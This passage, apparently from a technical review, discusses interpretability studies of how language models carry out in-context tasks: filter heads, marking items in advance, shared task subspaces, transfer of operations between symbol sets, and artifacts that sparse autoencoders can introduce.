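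|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give its letter in multiple choice | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The four selection tasks clearly depend on these heads, while counting and checking for a match mostly don't. The multiple-choice result is worse than random guessing among the options, so removing the heads may have disrupted the form of the answer as well as the choice of item.

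Filter heads chosen on one selection task mostly worked on the others too, but conditions taken from "first match" or "last match" prompts transferred poorly to other tasks. The heads' query in those prompts may mix the condition with the position, even though Todd and colleagues could change "first" to "last" by adding a vector.

Filter heads are also mostly different from function-vector heads. Only seven of Llama's 79 filter heads were among its top 79 function-vector heads. Moving the queries of function-vector heads almost never transferred the condition, although this is a weak test of heads that carry the task in their outputs rather than their queries. Removing the function-vector heads lowered accuracy to 88.3%, so they do contribute something. A search for shared parts limited to function vectors would have missed the filter almost entirely.

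### Adding two conditions

Sharma and colleagues also added the queries for two conditions, such as "fruit" and "vehicle". The model then preferred the one item that met either condition in 65% of cases. They describe the result as an "or", and the arithmetic of attention shows why this could work. For two queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a key $k$,

$$(q_1+q_2)\cdot k = q_1\cdot k + q_2\cdot k,$$

so an item scores well if it matches either query.

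But an item that matches both queries scores higher. Suppose the conditions are "red" and "fruit", and each match is worth one point. An apple scores 2, a banana and a fire engine score 1 each, and a pen scores 0. The model would then favour the apple, and this behaviour is closer to "and" than to "or". In the experiment, only one item on the list met either condition, so the test couldn't distinguish "and" from "or". Lists that contain an apple, a banana and a fire engine would distinguish them.

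### Marking the items in advance

The filter heads lose most of their influence if the question comes before the list. In Gemma, moving the condition from one prompt to another worked 82.4% of the time when the question came at the end of both prompts, but only 5.5% of the time when it came at the start.

The model still answers almost perfectly in both cases, so it must use another method. Sharma and colleagues give this example in their conference slides: "Find the fruit. (a) apple, (b) watch, (c) monkey." Because the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store a mark on the apple. At the end, it only has to find the mark. It can't do this if the question comes last, because it reads "apple" before the instruction to find a fruit.

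To test this, the researchers replaced each item's hidden states with those of the same word in a neutral text, which removes any mark. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last.

The researchers also moved the mark to an item that answered neither question in the main test. To do this, they ran the same list with a different question for each item, then combined the resulting states so that only that item was marked. Llama chose the marked item when the question came first, but the mark had almost no effect when the question came last.

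So the model doesn't perform even this operation the same way in every case. Two prompts with the same list, condition and answer can depend on different mechanisms when the question comes first in one and last in the other. The separation isn't complete, since in Llama a condition taken from a question-first prompt still worked 40% of the time in a question-last prompt. But a researcher who tested only question-first prompts might have concluded that the model has no reusable filter.

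### A small subspace for many relations

Parts could also take the form of shared dimensions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, begin with linear tasks, where the model must infer a vector $w$ from examples of $y = w\cdot x$. They assume that related tasks differ in only a few directions, so that $w = U\beta$. The columns of $U$ are the shared directions, and $\beta$ contains the few numbers that distinguish one task from another. Then

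$$w\cdot x = (U\beta)\cdot x = \beta\cdot(U^\top x),$$

so only the part of the input that lies along the shared directions matters. If $x$ has 4,000 entries but the tasks differ in only five directions, the examples need to determine only five numbers. The theory says that the main error in estimating the task depends on these five dimensions and not on all 4,000. The other dimensions can add error through correlations with the shared ones, including chance correlations in a small set of examples.

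If a language model works in a similar way, its information about the task should lie in a small part of the residual stream. Tang and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with prompts that demonstrate factual relations. They corrupted the examples so that they no longer showed a consistent relation, then restored only some directions of the hidden state from the clean prompt. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

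$$\frac{\text{accuracy after restoring} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}.$$

Restoring 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the loss, while restoring all the others recovered none. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 90% to 40%, restoring the small subspace would have raised it to about 79%. Inserting the state for another relation moved the predictions toward that relation. The same general pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in a separate test with rules across languages.

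These results suggest that the task information is compact, but not necessarily that tasks share it. Any 70 vectors fit in a 70-dimensional subspace, even if they have nothing in common, so a small subspace is evidence of sharing only if it works for many more relations than it has dimensions. Subspaces of the same size taken from other tasks had little effect, which fits better with separate subspaces for different kinds of task than with one space for all tasks.

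A subspace also doesn't come divided into parts. We can rotate its axes with a matrix $R$ and rotate $\beta$ the opposite way, and the task stays the same:

$$(UR)(R^\top\beta) = U\beta.$$

Tang and colleagues note that data can at best identify the subspace, not a particular set of axes. So even if their theory is right, it doesn't determine whether the French vector consists of "translate" and "French" or of two other directions that span the same plane.

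### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

If an operation is a reusable part, it should still work when the symbols change but their structure doesn't. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters "a" to "p", and four-digit binary strings. Each set wraps around, so the first symbol follows the last. The operations were to give the next symbol, the previous symbol, or the mirror image. The mirror image swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on.

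The experiment tries to change one operation into another. For the number 3, Shan subtracts the hidden state for "next" from the hidden state for "previous", then adds the difference while the model is finding the letter after "i". If the difference represents the change from "next" to "previous", the model's output should shift from "j" toward "h". The letter "i" is in position 8, counting from 0, so it doesn't correspond to the number 3. This makes it harder for the difference to produce the shift just by carrying over the answer from the number task.

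Shan fixed 36 candidates and the criteria for success in advance. The candidates combined two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six changes of operation. To pass, a candidate had to work in both directions, such as numbers to letters and letters to numbers, and do better than both a difference for the wrong operation and random vectors of the same length. The experiment had two stages. In the first, the model was accurate enough for 12 candidates to qualify, and five passed. In the second, six qualified and three passed. Only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, with one of the two wordings, passed both stages ($p = 0.007$ after correcting for all 36 candidates).

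The low number of passes is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because most candidates failed to qualify. If a model can't do an operation reliably on its own, the experiment can't show whether that operation transfers. Repeating the successful case with different software gave the same effects, but the repeat used the same model and layers, so it mainly rules out a programming error. Shan concludes only that one candidate transferred in one model.

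Unfortunately, the successful candidate is also the one that a simpler explanation fits best. For any symbol $x$, changing from "next" to "previous" moves the answer by

$$(x-1)-(x+1) = -2.$$

The difference might therefore mean "two places back" instead of "do the other operation", since that would also take "j" to "h". Shan chose layers just before the point where the answer itself starts to transfer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

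Switching the operation to "mirror" would distinguish the explanations better. For the number 3, "next" gives 4 and "mirror" gives 12, which is eight places forward. For "i", "next" gives "j" and "mirror" gives "h", which is two places back. A vector that meant "eight places forward" would take "j" to "b", while one that changed the operation would take it to "h". No candidate vector for switching to "mirror" passed both stages. The month-shift vectors show that a vector can encode a nearby step when researchers expect a general rule.

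### Parts that come from the method

The choice of method can affect whether the parts look shared or specific. Sparse autoencoders penalize the sum of the coefficients, and so does the cleaning procedure of Kharlapenko and colleagues. Suppose that a task vector is exactly $a+b$, where $a$ is a feature for "translate", $b$ is a feature for "French", and the two are at right angles with length 1. If the SAE has also learned a combined feature $t$ of length 1, there are two ways to write the same vector:

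$$a + b = \sqrt2\,t, \qquad\text{where}\qquad t = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

The coefficients add up to 2 on the left and to about 1.41 on the right. Both versions have the same effect on the model, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature for the whole task. A larger SAE can fit more of these combined features, so it could make tasks look more separate even though the model hasn't changed.

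The choice of SAE seems to affect the results. In Gemma 2 2B, cleaned task vectors contained more features with strong effects when the SAE had about 65,000 features than when it had about 16,000, although the researchers suspect that the penalty was too weak. In Gemma 1 2B, some detection features were narrower than the task. In the task of naming professions, for example, one feature was active on mentions of journalism but not on professions in general. The researchers attribute this to the limits of their SAEs.

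Selecting subspaces and heads by their effect has a related problem. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that changing a subspace can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the task. This objection is weaker for the filter heads, because heads chosen using objects also worked on professions, but the researchers still chose them because they produced the desired switch.

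A good check would be to build a task that wasn't used to find the features. Researchers could find a "translate" feature using only French, Spanish and Italian, and a "German" feature using ordinary German text. They would then inject both into English words at strengths fixed beforehand and count the correct German translations. Repeating this with SAEs of different sizes and random starting points would show how much the result depends on the decomposition. The combination should work with most of the SAEs if the model uses "translate" and "German" as parts. If it works with only one, the parts are probably artifacts of that SAE.
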